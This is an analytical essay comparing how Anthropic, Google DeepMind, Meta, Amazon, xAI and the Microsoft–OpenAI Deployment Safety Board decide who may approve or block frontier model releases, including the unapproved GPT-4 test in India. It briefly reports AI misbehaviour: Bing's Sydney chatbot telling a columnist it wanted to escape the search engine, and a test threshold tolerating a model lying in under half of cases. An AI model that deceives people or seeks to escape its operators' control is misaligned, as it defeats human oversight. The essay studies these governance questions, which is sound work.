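Until February 2026, the policy limited what Amodei and the RSO could approve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were stricter for more capable models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

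Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the unilateral commitment. The company now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt itself from the stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry, and does not promise to meet the stricter ones alone. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which are public targets rather than "hard commitments".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race where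 some competitors are careless, which is when a company is under the most pressure to launch.

Anthropic said it made the change partly because, if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses influence and the chance to do safety research on the best models. It also said the thresholds had proved ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

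Some of the stricter safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". The company could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

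The collective-action argument is serious, but a promise to pause regardless of rivals matters most when pausing would put a developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic removed the promise before it faced that situation. Version 3.4 acknowledges that the situation Anthropic fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen".

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the risks of AI, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The main charge was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The campaign's organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its pause commitment, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

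The old rule was less firm than this criticism implies. A critic in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the first version let Anthropic decide after a test that it had been too conservative. The 2024 version replaced preset tests with what the critic called "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan". That year, Anthropic found that it had completed one round of tests three days late. It explained that staff had used the time to improve the tests, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six.

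On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Version 3.0 still gave the approvers more discretion. Under the old rule, they had to find that safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Now they can acknowledge that a model poses a significant risk and release it because they think the benefits outweigh that risk. This may make Risk Reports more honest, since nobody has to call a risk low in order to launch. It also makes it harder to demand a refusal, because the RSO can no longer argue that the policy forbids a launch when a safeguard is missing.

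Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to the policy, including loosening it further, but the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's leadership can change its framework after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group.

### Releases, restrictions and a pause

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The measures for public use were meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons, and included filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic later explained that when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it adopted the safeguards as a precaution. The threshold therefore led to a conditional release, the outcome the policy was meant to produce.

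In the same month, version 2.2 made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft by one of a few employees. The argument is reasonable, but the timing of the change shows how a company can alter a requirement just as it begins to apply. In its account of the activation, Anthropic does not identify who made the decision. Amodei and Kaplan probably did, because the LessWrong critic describes the 2024 version as resting on their judgement and the two revisions since then had been minor.

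By November 2026 Anthropic was restricting access to some models by type of customer. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two releases of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is generally available. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Under version 3.4 the RSO must approve deployment decisions, which should have included both releases, but the policy does not require Anthropic to publish that approval.

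Three weeks later the company went further by pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

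Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. The group thought its model slightly understated the delay's effect.

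The group expected more from another Anthropic measure, an experimental 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. The group estimated that, if Anthropic continued this practice, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

The pause is good evidence that Anthropic's management will sometimes give up time and revenue even when no binding promise requires it. It is much weaker evidence that the RSO can stop a launch, because Lotz's account attributes the delay to the company and does not mention the RSO, the board or the trust. Version 3.1 already stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit, and the company can presumably also decide when to resume.

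In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that doing so safely was impossible. In the same essay, as quoted by Lifland, he argued that the government should be able to block public releases and internal training or deployment that present an unacceptable risk to the public. Such a law would subject Amodei's own launch decisions to a government veto.

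## How Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI assign the decision

OpenAI and Anthropic both give the chief executive a part in the launch decision. Meta's published rules instead give the decision to an executive below the chief executive, and Amazon's give it to a small group of senior leaders. Google DeepMind's framework requires approval from a body it does not name. xAI's published rules set numerical conditions for release but do not name anyone who decides whether to go ahead.

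### Google DeepMind: an unnamed "governance function"

Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory and builds the Gemini models. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April, the newest version on the lab's *Frontier Safety* page. The framework's main capability thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for significant but not severe harm.

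Staff test a new frontier model against these levels before its first release outside Google. Each CCL has an alert threshold set slightly below it to give early warning. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the CCL and prepare a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If they judge that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead be to move the alert threshold. If a model has reached a CCL, they must also write a safety case, a checkable argument that the safeguards have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level.

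The decision then passes to another body. A model that has reached a CCL or TCL can be released externally "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". "Determines" gives this function more than an advisory role, and "only after" makes no launch the default. If the function could not reach a decision, the release would be delayed, whereas OpenAI's leadership can decide without waiting for the SAG.

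The framework does not identify the function. Its three-sentence governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures", but names no body, officer or tie-breaking rule. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall but called the new governance section "thin".

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published two months before version 3.1, states that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". The forum is therefore the best candidate for the unnamed function, but the match is not certain. A separate safety body might judge the residual risk before the forum considers the launch as a whole, and could then block a release that the forum wanted. If the forum does both jobs, the same people weigh the danger and the reasons to launch, and nobody outside the forum has a veto.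 Neither document names the forum's members or chair, gives its voting rule, or identifies who can appoint or remove someone with the power to block a release.

Google used to name more of the bodies involved. The February 2025 version of the framework, Google DeepMind (2025), gave three examples of councils that would review and approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold: Google DeepMind's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. Version 3.1 names none of them. At least the Responsibility and Safety Council seems to have continued, since Google mentions it when describing its work on robots. The councils may still review models that reach a CCL, but the current framework does not require it.

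A fourth body, the AGI Futures Council, has more senior members, drawn from Google's management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. Google says the council gives "perspectives and recommendations" on long-term questions. That description includes no power to approve or stop a particular model.

Outsiders know that procedures exist for escalating disagreements, but not who the disagreements go to. The framework is firmer about records. Staff must produce a residual risk assessment for any model that reaches a threshold, and also a safety case if the model reaches a CCL. After release, they must send material updates to the safety case to the governance function. The framework does not require anyone to record dissent or explain why the function rejected a reviewer's advice.

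### What the function has to approve

At Google DeepMind, the governance function's authority depends on the type of danger. If outsiders might misuse a model, the function must approve its external release, but Google's own staff can use the model without that approval. If the model could speed up AI research or escape human control, the function must also approve high-risk internal uses, such as building security systems or automating research. Further training doesn't need approval in either case, although the company must still protect the model's weights.

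Small releases need less assessment. The company can give a model to a few trusted testers without a full capability assessment if the function accepts the risk. A later version of a released model needs a new assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the earlier case for safety. Both exceptions are sensible for minor changes, but whoever decides what counts as minor also decides whether the function sees a new assessment.

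The function may also consider rivals' models. Under the framework, Google's release probably adds little risk if another company's model is equally capable and less well protected. Unlike Anthropic's policy, the framework does not require a higher body to approve a decision that depends heavily on this argument.

The line between internal and external approval will matter more as models take over research work. A model reaches the lowest CCL for AI research only if it has already been used to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published with the model in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some components with people still involved. That finding counts against Argon having reached the level, but it rests on Google's knowledge of its own research,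 which the framework explicitly allows as evidence and an outside tester would struggle to check.

### The rewritten evaluation of Bard

A 2023 dispute at Google shows how advice can change before it reaches the decision-maker. In March, two employees whose job was to review AI products recommended against launching Bard, the chatbot that later became Gemini, because they thought it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. The *New York Times* reported in April that Jen Gennai, the director of their group, had altered their risk evaluation, removing the recommendation and playing down the dangers. Google had launched Bard in March.

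Gennai disputed this account, telling the newspaper that the edits had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks, and that the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed because Bard was an experiment. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of such debates. In a later Bloomberg report, Gennai denied having made the decision alone, saying that a group of senior leaders from product, research and business had received the analysis and agreed to a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

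It is unclear from public accounts whether the edited document was fairer than the original. According to Gennai's defence, the reviewers could describe dangers but had no authority even to recommend against a launch. The senior leaders could then approve Bard without formally overriding anyone, because the document they received no longer contained an objection.

Bard came out more than a year before Google DeepMind's first safety framework, so the case is poor evidence of how the company treats reviewers now. It does show a weakness that a newer framework could fix by requiring reviewers' original conclusions to be attached to any edited version. Anthropic's policy has a similar rule, under which the board receives staff comments together with the Risk Report. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework has no equivalent.

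### Meta: from a "leadership team" to a named office

Meta's first framework, published in February 2025 and archived by AGORA, left the decision to a "leadership team", which could ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the model. Its successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, gives the main role to the Chief AI Officer, supported by a Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta announced the change in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* on 8 April 2026, the day it unveiled its model Muse Spark. Alexandr Wang was Chief AI Officer at the time (Kahn 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*).

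The rules for dangerous models changed as well. Under the 2025 rules, staff had to stop developing a model at the critical level, and could not release one at the high level, unless safeguards brought the risk down. In the new table, the same rows are headed "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". Both versions allow a high-risk model to launch once safeguards have reduced its risk to moderate, so the practical change is smaller than the change in wording. But the default has shifted from stopping unless someone shows that the safeguards work to continuing with safeguards in place.

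Meta's new framework is inconsistent about who makes the final decision. In one passage, "the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk" decides whether to request more testing, require more safeguards or approve deployment. A later passage makes the director responsible for carrying out deployments "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer". Read alone, the first passage lets the director approve a launch without the Chief AI Officer, which the second does not allow. Meta probably intended to let the director handle requests for tests and safeguards but require the Chief AI Officer's approval to launch, which would reconcile the two passages.

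The choice between these readings matters less in a dispute because the Chief AI Officer supervises the director. A director who demanded another month of testing could delay a launch only as long as the Chief AI Officer allowed it. The framework requires the Chief AI Officer to give the director enough staff, money and computing power, but it does not protect a director who refuses to approve a launch. It also does not state who appoints either officer.

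The two officers also jointly assign each model's risk level before safeguards, and here the framework uses "and" instead of "or". The level determines which security measures Meta must put in place before it can consider deployment. The framework has no tie-breaking rule for cases where one officer rates a model high and the other moderate, though the supervisor would presumably prevail.

Other parts of Meta might be able to stop a launch. All new launches go through a mandatory risk review, which "verifies implementation prior to launch" of the measures against risk. Such a review can normally block a launch, but the framework does not state who runs it or what happens if the Chief AI Officer disagrees with the result. An internal governance function "periodically reviews" risk management, which suggests that it checks the overall system more than it judges each model. The board "provides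 oversight" of product and regulatory compliance, but the framework gives it no specific step before a release.

### Scores that stop a Meta launch

In some fields, most clearly cybersecurity, Meta lets a test result provisionally decide whether a launch can proceed. Staff first give the model simple challenges, each with a single target, few defences and a solution that takes a few steps. If the model's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts reaches 75% in any category of challenge, Meta provisionally treats the model as high-risk for the planned deployment and will not proceed with it until staff have finished harder tests.

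Those harder tests include breaking into a simulated corporate network of several machines from start to finish. The model would be high-risk if, for example, it completed even one of the most difficult tests without setting off an alert. Until the tests are finished, a staff member who wants to hold back the launch only needs to point to an unfinished test, without having to persuade the Chief AI Officer that the model is dangerous.

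Meta also gives illustrative thresholds for biology safeguards, whereas OpenAI leaves the required confidence to judgement. On one set of dangerous biology questions, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, or 40% when testers use a typical range of jailbreaks. A reviewer can check these thresholds, but the second is lenient, since a model could give unsafe answers to most of the jailbreak questions and still pass. Meta may set higher thresholds for more capable models or riskier deployments. For a high-risk model, it also requires strong additional evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack, so meeting the two thresholds would not be enough.

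Meta's framework requires more public explanation than Google DeepMind's. For each frontier release, closed or open, Meta promises a preparedness report with the test results, the safeguards, the reasons for the deployment decision and details of the internal process "that recommended the model for deployment". It must also explain redactions where it can. These commitments do not require Meta to publish the views of reviewers who disagreed.

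The report can also come out after the model. Meta announced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and presented the safety report as part of that announcement, but the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 28 April. It concludes that safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", the company's assistant. Meta's framework calls only for publication "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", so outside readers cannot count on seeing the case for a release in time to object to it.

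### Releases that nobody can reverse

The limits of that conclusion matter because Meta has often published its models' weights, which it cannot recall. If staff find a new jailbreak in a model that runs only in Meta AI, they can patch it or close the accounts of people who used it. They can do neither for a copy on someone else's computer, and a skilled user can retrain that copy so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. A veto before an open release is therefore far more useful than a board's power to reverse the decision afterwards.

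The evidence also has to cover a longer period, because other people may build tools that make a published model more capable a year later, when its developer can no longer add a safeguard. Assessors of an open model therefore have to predict new dangers instead of assuming, as they can with a closed model, that staff will respond to them.

Meta's framework requires harder tests for open releases and for releases that let customers retrain the model. Testers must assume that attackers will modify the model. Staff also train it themselves in the dangerous field to estimate the most it could do. If Meta publishes the weights of a model it first released in closed form, it must update the preparedness report. Meta therefore could not release Muse Spark's weights solely because it had concluded that the model was safe enough for Meta AI.

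The framework's governance section gives the same two officers the decision on both open and closed releases, so the harder tests do not require approval from anyone more senior. Requiring board approval would make more sense for an open release than for an ordinary launch, because the board could not correct a mistake later. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has acknowledged that the company needs to be "careful about what we choose to open source", as Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs* reported, but this statement of intent does not give anyone a veto.

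Google DeepMind's framework treats open weights mainly as an exception to its security rules. It recommends a level of protection against theft for each critical capability level (CCL), but allows a lower level of protection if the company judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". The governance function must still accept the residual risk of releasing a model that has reached a threshold. The framework does not specify who weighs the benefits, or require them to exceed the risks by any margin.

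### Amazon: approval by senior leaders

Amazon, which develops the Nova models, published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in February 2025. In that version, the company committed not to deploy a model that had crossed a critical threshold until the model had appropriate safeguards. The staff who ran the tests had to report any result above a threshold to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice-president in charge of the team that develops the model.

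Amazon's senior leadership then had to "approve" the safeguards before deployment, which made their approval a condition of launch. They also had to "review" the evidence on how well the safeguards worked as part of a go/no-go decision, but it was up to them to decide what followed from that evidence.

Of the three recipients, the chief security officer is the most likely to block a launch for safety reasons, because the senior vice-president is responsible for the product. But the 2025 text did not give each of them a vote or include a way to resolve disagreements between them, so it is unclear whether the chief security officer had a veto or could only advise. The framework also did not cover how the officers could lose their posts. The company promised to publish information about safety tests in the documents that accompany a new model, but those documents need not mention disagreements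 among the leaders.

### xAI: risk owners and numerical limits

xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk that makes the Grok models, took a different approach in the August 2025 version of its *Risk Management Framework*. It set pass marks for release. For dangerous requests in fields such as biological weapons, Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20. On MASK, a test of whether a model lies when it has a reason to, Grok had to be dishonest less than half the time.

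Like OpenAI's "blocking" alignment tests, these thresholds could stop a launch even if nobody objected, as long as nobody can waive a failure. They leave a chief executive less room to decide that a model has passed than OpenAI's test of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk does. But their effect also depends on who chooses the questions and who can order a retest. The honesty limit was also weak, since a model that lied in 45% of the tests would have met it.

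In its 2025 framework, xAI said it intended to designate "risk owners" to work on reducing risks in areas including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It did not name them, and responsibility for a risk does not necessarily include power over a launch. Nor did it identify who approved a release or settled a dispute between a risk owner and the people who wanted to ship the model. An outsider could reasonably guess that Musk had the final word, based on his control of the company.

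The Amazon and xAI rules described here date from 2025, so they are weaker evidence of current practice than Google DeepMind's and Meta's April 2026 frameworks.

### What the comparative surveys measure

Cross-company surveys give only limited help with these gaps. METR compares twelve companies' published frameworks and identifies the elements they share, but it uses version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and Meta's original one, both since replaced. The Future of Life Institute uses reviewers to grade companies in six domains. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and placed it first in five domains, including governance. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received one of three failing grades. A good governance grade does not mean that a company has settled who prevails in a dispute. Anthropic led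 that domain although its policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

| | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Meta (April 2026) | Amazon (February 2025) | xAI (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | An unnamed "governance function", probably the Launch Review forum | The Chief AI Officer; one passage also lets the Director of Alignment and Risk approve | Senior leadership, without a single named decision-maker | Not stated |
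| Who can block? | The governance function, for releases above a threshold | The Chief AI Officer; possibly the company-wide risk review; unfinished cyber tests in some cases | Senior leadership, by not approving safeguards; no individual veto stated | Nobody named; failed pass marks should stop a release |
| Who appoints and dismisses the blocker? | Not stated | Not stated; the Chief AI Officer supervises the director | Not stated | Not stated |
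| What happens on disagreement? | Escalation, to an unnamed destination | No rule; the Chief AI Officer is the senior of the two officers | No rule | No rule |
| What does the company record? | Residual risk assessment, and a safety case at a CCL | Public preparedness report with reasons for the decision | Internal reports of threshold results; public summary of safety tests | Test results against the pass marks; no stated record of disputes |

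## The Deployment Safety Board shared by Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers and builds them into its own products, so either company can release an OpenAI model to the public. In 2021 they set up a joint body, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), to review models before release. A year later, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval.

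### What Microsoft has disclosed about the board

Microsoft (2023) described the DSB in a policy paper for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. The companies expected to need a thorough review of safety and alignment before releases, and created one well before any law or outside commitment required it. They agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review, which should happen before a model's first release or "downstream deployment". Downstream deployment presumably covers adding a model to a product such as Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

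Staff at both companies prepare detailed documents for the board on how they have identified, measured and managed a model's risks. The documents cover attack testing and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. By the time of the summit, the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft also ran its own review of the model inside the finished product, where engineers can add further safeguards such as filters.

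Microsoft's description leaves out most of what determines who can block a launch. It does not name the board's members or give each company's number of seats, the voting rule or a way to settle a deadlock. It calls the board's work a "review" and does not state that a launch needs the board's approval, though press accounts describe approval as a requirement. If those accounts are right, and if the companies had equal votes and no tie-breaking rule, each could have vetoed the other's launches. If the board could only advise, Microsoft could reject its conclusions but could not skip the review.

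### The test in India

Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without their knowledge, before OpenAI announced the model in March 2023. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz.

Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India complained on Microsoft's forum on 23 November 2022 about disturbing replies from the chatbot, code-named Sydney. The date fits the GPT-4 test, but GPT-4 may not have written the replies, because Microsoft had been testing chatbots in India for two years.

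Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the missing approval public in June 2024 in comments to the *New York Times*. He also said that the DSB, once it learned of the test, did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied the account and said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the *New Yorker* investigation, but it probably came in 2024, soon after the denial.

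Microsoft had already given an incomplete answer in February 2023, when Sydney's strange behaviour became news. A spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. The first tests may well have used earlier models, but the spokesperson did not mention the more recent test with GPT-4.

OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance, apparently in the winter of 2022. As Natasha McCauley, then a director, left a board meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. According to the *New Yorker* passage that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, Sam Altman had spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine that it "was kind of completely ignored".

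The wider release followed in February 2023. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses if Microsoft built the early model into Bing, and that Microsoft went ahead. Within days, the chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine.

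Microsoft took some precautions in launching Bing's chatbot. Its 2023 paper describes several rounds of attack testing before a limited preview, some of them with OpenAI, and a gradual release meant to catch problems early. It also lists limits on conversation length among the safeguards. But the Indian test was also meant to catch problems early, and the November complaint was a warning of the behaviour that embarrassed the company in February. A board that had approved the test and followed its results would have had a good chance of seeing that warning in time.

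### Disputed approvals for GPT-4 and its successor

Directors also had reason to doubt what they heard about models that did go to the DSB. In 2025, Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Altman had told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that the DSB had approved only one.

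OpenAI's side is hard to establish. Windows Central reports in a short summary that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed "the allegations", but does not specify which ones. An honest misunderstanding is possible, since a director could hear "approved" when a reviewer had simply not objected so far. Toner's request for the documents was still the right response, because it settled the question without anyone having to judge Altman's motives.

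A later dispute concerned whether a model needed review at all. In May 2026, lawyers in *Musk v. OpenAI*, in which Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose, played a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

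According to AI Directory, Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's, and then made sure that the model went through the board anyway. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, instead argued to the jury that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none.

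If both accounts concern the same model, they contradict each other on whether the review took place. Murati's deserves more weight, because she was under oath and describing her own actions, while Molo was asking an expert witness to assume facts he hoped to prove. But the detail that she sent the model to the board comes from a brief secondary report. More importantly, in both accounts Altman wrongly said the model could skip the review.

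The expert, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. This standard is sensible because a board that objects only when a skipped review leads to harm will learn too late which reviews its managers skip.

McCauley testified that the directors had developed "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Such doubts contributed to their decision to remove Altman in November 2023. The trial did not settle what had happened to the safety reviews. Musk's claims were about OpenAI's shift toward profit, and an advisory jury sided with OpenAI. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

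### How a launch can get past an approval requirement

An approval requirement stops a launch only if the launching team cannot, or will not, ship without approval. For the test in India, Microsoft had the model, the servers and the search engine. As far as is publicly known, no technical control blocked access to the model until the DSB recorded a decision. The board's power therefore depended on Microsoft's staff choosing to wait for its decision, even though they wanted to run the test.

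A product team could also easily have regarded the Indian test as research rather than a launch, because it was limited to one country and came before the official release. The rule Microsoft published in 2023 seems to cover the test, since real users were getting a new model through a product, but the companies may have worded the rule differently in 2022. If a rule requires review of "releases" without defining the term, teams can treat tests like this one as exempt.

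OpenAI's directors could have demanded that Microsoft stop the test, or at least insisted on a review before the February launch, but they learned about it too late. They learned more about it from an employee in a corridor than from hours of formal briefing. Their main source of information was Altman, who had reasons to protect the partnership with Microsoft. McCauley told the court that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed.

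In Murati's account, the same requirement held under pressure. When she heard second-hand that the model was exempt, she asked the person who was supposed to have granted the exemption, and she had enough authority to send the model for review. Toner similarly asked for documents, though a director who asks for proof after a launch can only correct the record.

Both checks depended on one person's suspicion, and procedures could replace much of that suspicion. The company could bar engineers from making a model available to a product team until the safety board's approval is on file. It could also require a lawyer to sign any exemption, and send approvals, refusals and exemptions directly to the directors. These procedures would not stop a chief executive determined to break the rules, but more people would have to take part, and the directors would find out sooner.

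### Whether the board still exists

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement as OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business. It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board survived the revision. Microsoft's current *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated February 2026, mentions neither OpenAI nor the board. OpenAI's description of its deployment decisions also omits the board.

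These omissions are weak evidence that the companies abolished the DSB, because both had already left it out of their published decision rules while the old agreement was in force. OpenAI's description dates from April 2025, six months before the revision, and the governance rules in Microsoft's February 2025 framework did not mention the board either. The board may have continued under a private agreement, or it may have stopped meeting before October 2025. Without newer evidence, readers cannot assume that it acts as a check on current OpenAI models.

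### How Microsoft decides now

Microsoft's framework gives the final decision to "Executive Officers" responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. It does not name these officers or specify their number. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, are plausible candidates because in 2023 they co-chaired the Responsible AI Council, a group of senior leaders that considered difficult questions. Natasha Crampton, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, must review any change to the framework, but it does not give her post a vote on launches.

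Staff first screen a frontier model with benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, at several points in training and again before deployment. They repeat the screening at least every six months. If a model has frontier abilities, staff then assess it in more depth and rate it low, medium, high or critical for dangers including weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of tracked dangers in 2026 but has not yet set levels for either.

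A model rated high or critical needs further review and safeguards that bring the rating down to medium or low. If Microsoft cannot reduce a risk enough, it promises to pause development and deployment until it can. This is close to the fixed limit that OpenAI dropped in 2025, and on paper it is stricter than OpenAI's present test, because no officer may approve a model that still rates high. Officers exercise their discretion when they decide whether to accept the rating. Staff may consider safeguards in the wider product and similar abilities in other available models, so choosing between medium and high takes a good deal of judgement.

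The officers receive the assessments and a recommendation to deploy, which must make the case that safeguards have reduced the risk to medium or low, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the residual risk, and that customers will be able to use it securely. The officers must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find the limits of the model's abilities. This last duty is unusual and useful because it requires the officers to question the quality of the testing as well as its results.

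The framework provides only for a recommendation in favour of deployment. Read literally, staff who thought a model unsafe could hold it back by not writing one, because the officers would have nothing to approve. In practice, an officer could probably assign the job to someone else, and no clause protects the original staff member's role in the decision. Employees can report concerns anonymously and are protected from retaliation, but a report does not delay a launch. The framework does not say how to resolve a disagreement between the officers, or require them to record why they rejected a warning. It provides for internal audit and oversight by Microsoft's board, but does not require the board to act before each release.

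The framework has a larger gap in its coverage of partners' models. It covers models that fall under frontier AI laws in the European Union, California and New York, and its text says it governs Microsoft's "first party" development. Another company's model is covered when Microsoft substantially fine-tunes it, which means using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If Microsoft does not know that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. Adapting a model for a product usually takes far less, so most OpenAI models that Microsoft sells or builds into its software probably never reach the Executive Officers under these rules.

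Such models still fall under Microsoft's general AI governance programme. Microsoft's 2026 *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a "central pre-release oversight process" that checks whether teams have dealt with risks, but it does not identify who makes the decision. If Microsoft wanted to test an unmodified early OpenAI model on Bing users today, as it did in India, this process would be the main published check inside the company. Its value would depend on whether the Bing team could start the test before the review was finished.

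## Boards, trusts and public authorities that can overrule management

On paper, OpenAI's directors had more power over their company than most corporate boards, because they could dismiss the chief executive without answering to shareholders. But they learned of Microsoft's test in India from an employee in a corridor, and when they dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, staff and investors forced them to take him back within days. Bodies outside management now have more specific powers. A committee can halt an OpenAI release, a trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and the European Commission can order a model off the market.

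### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In 2023 the board of a charity controlled OpenAI's commercial business. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no vote on the board. On 17 November four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, which they could legally do without anyone else's approval. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

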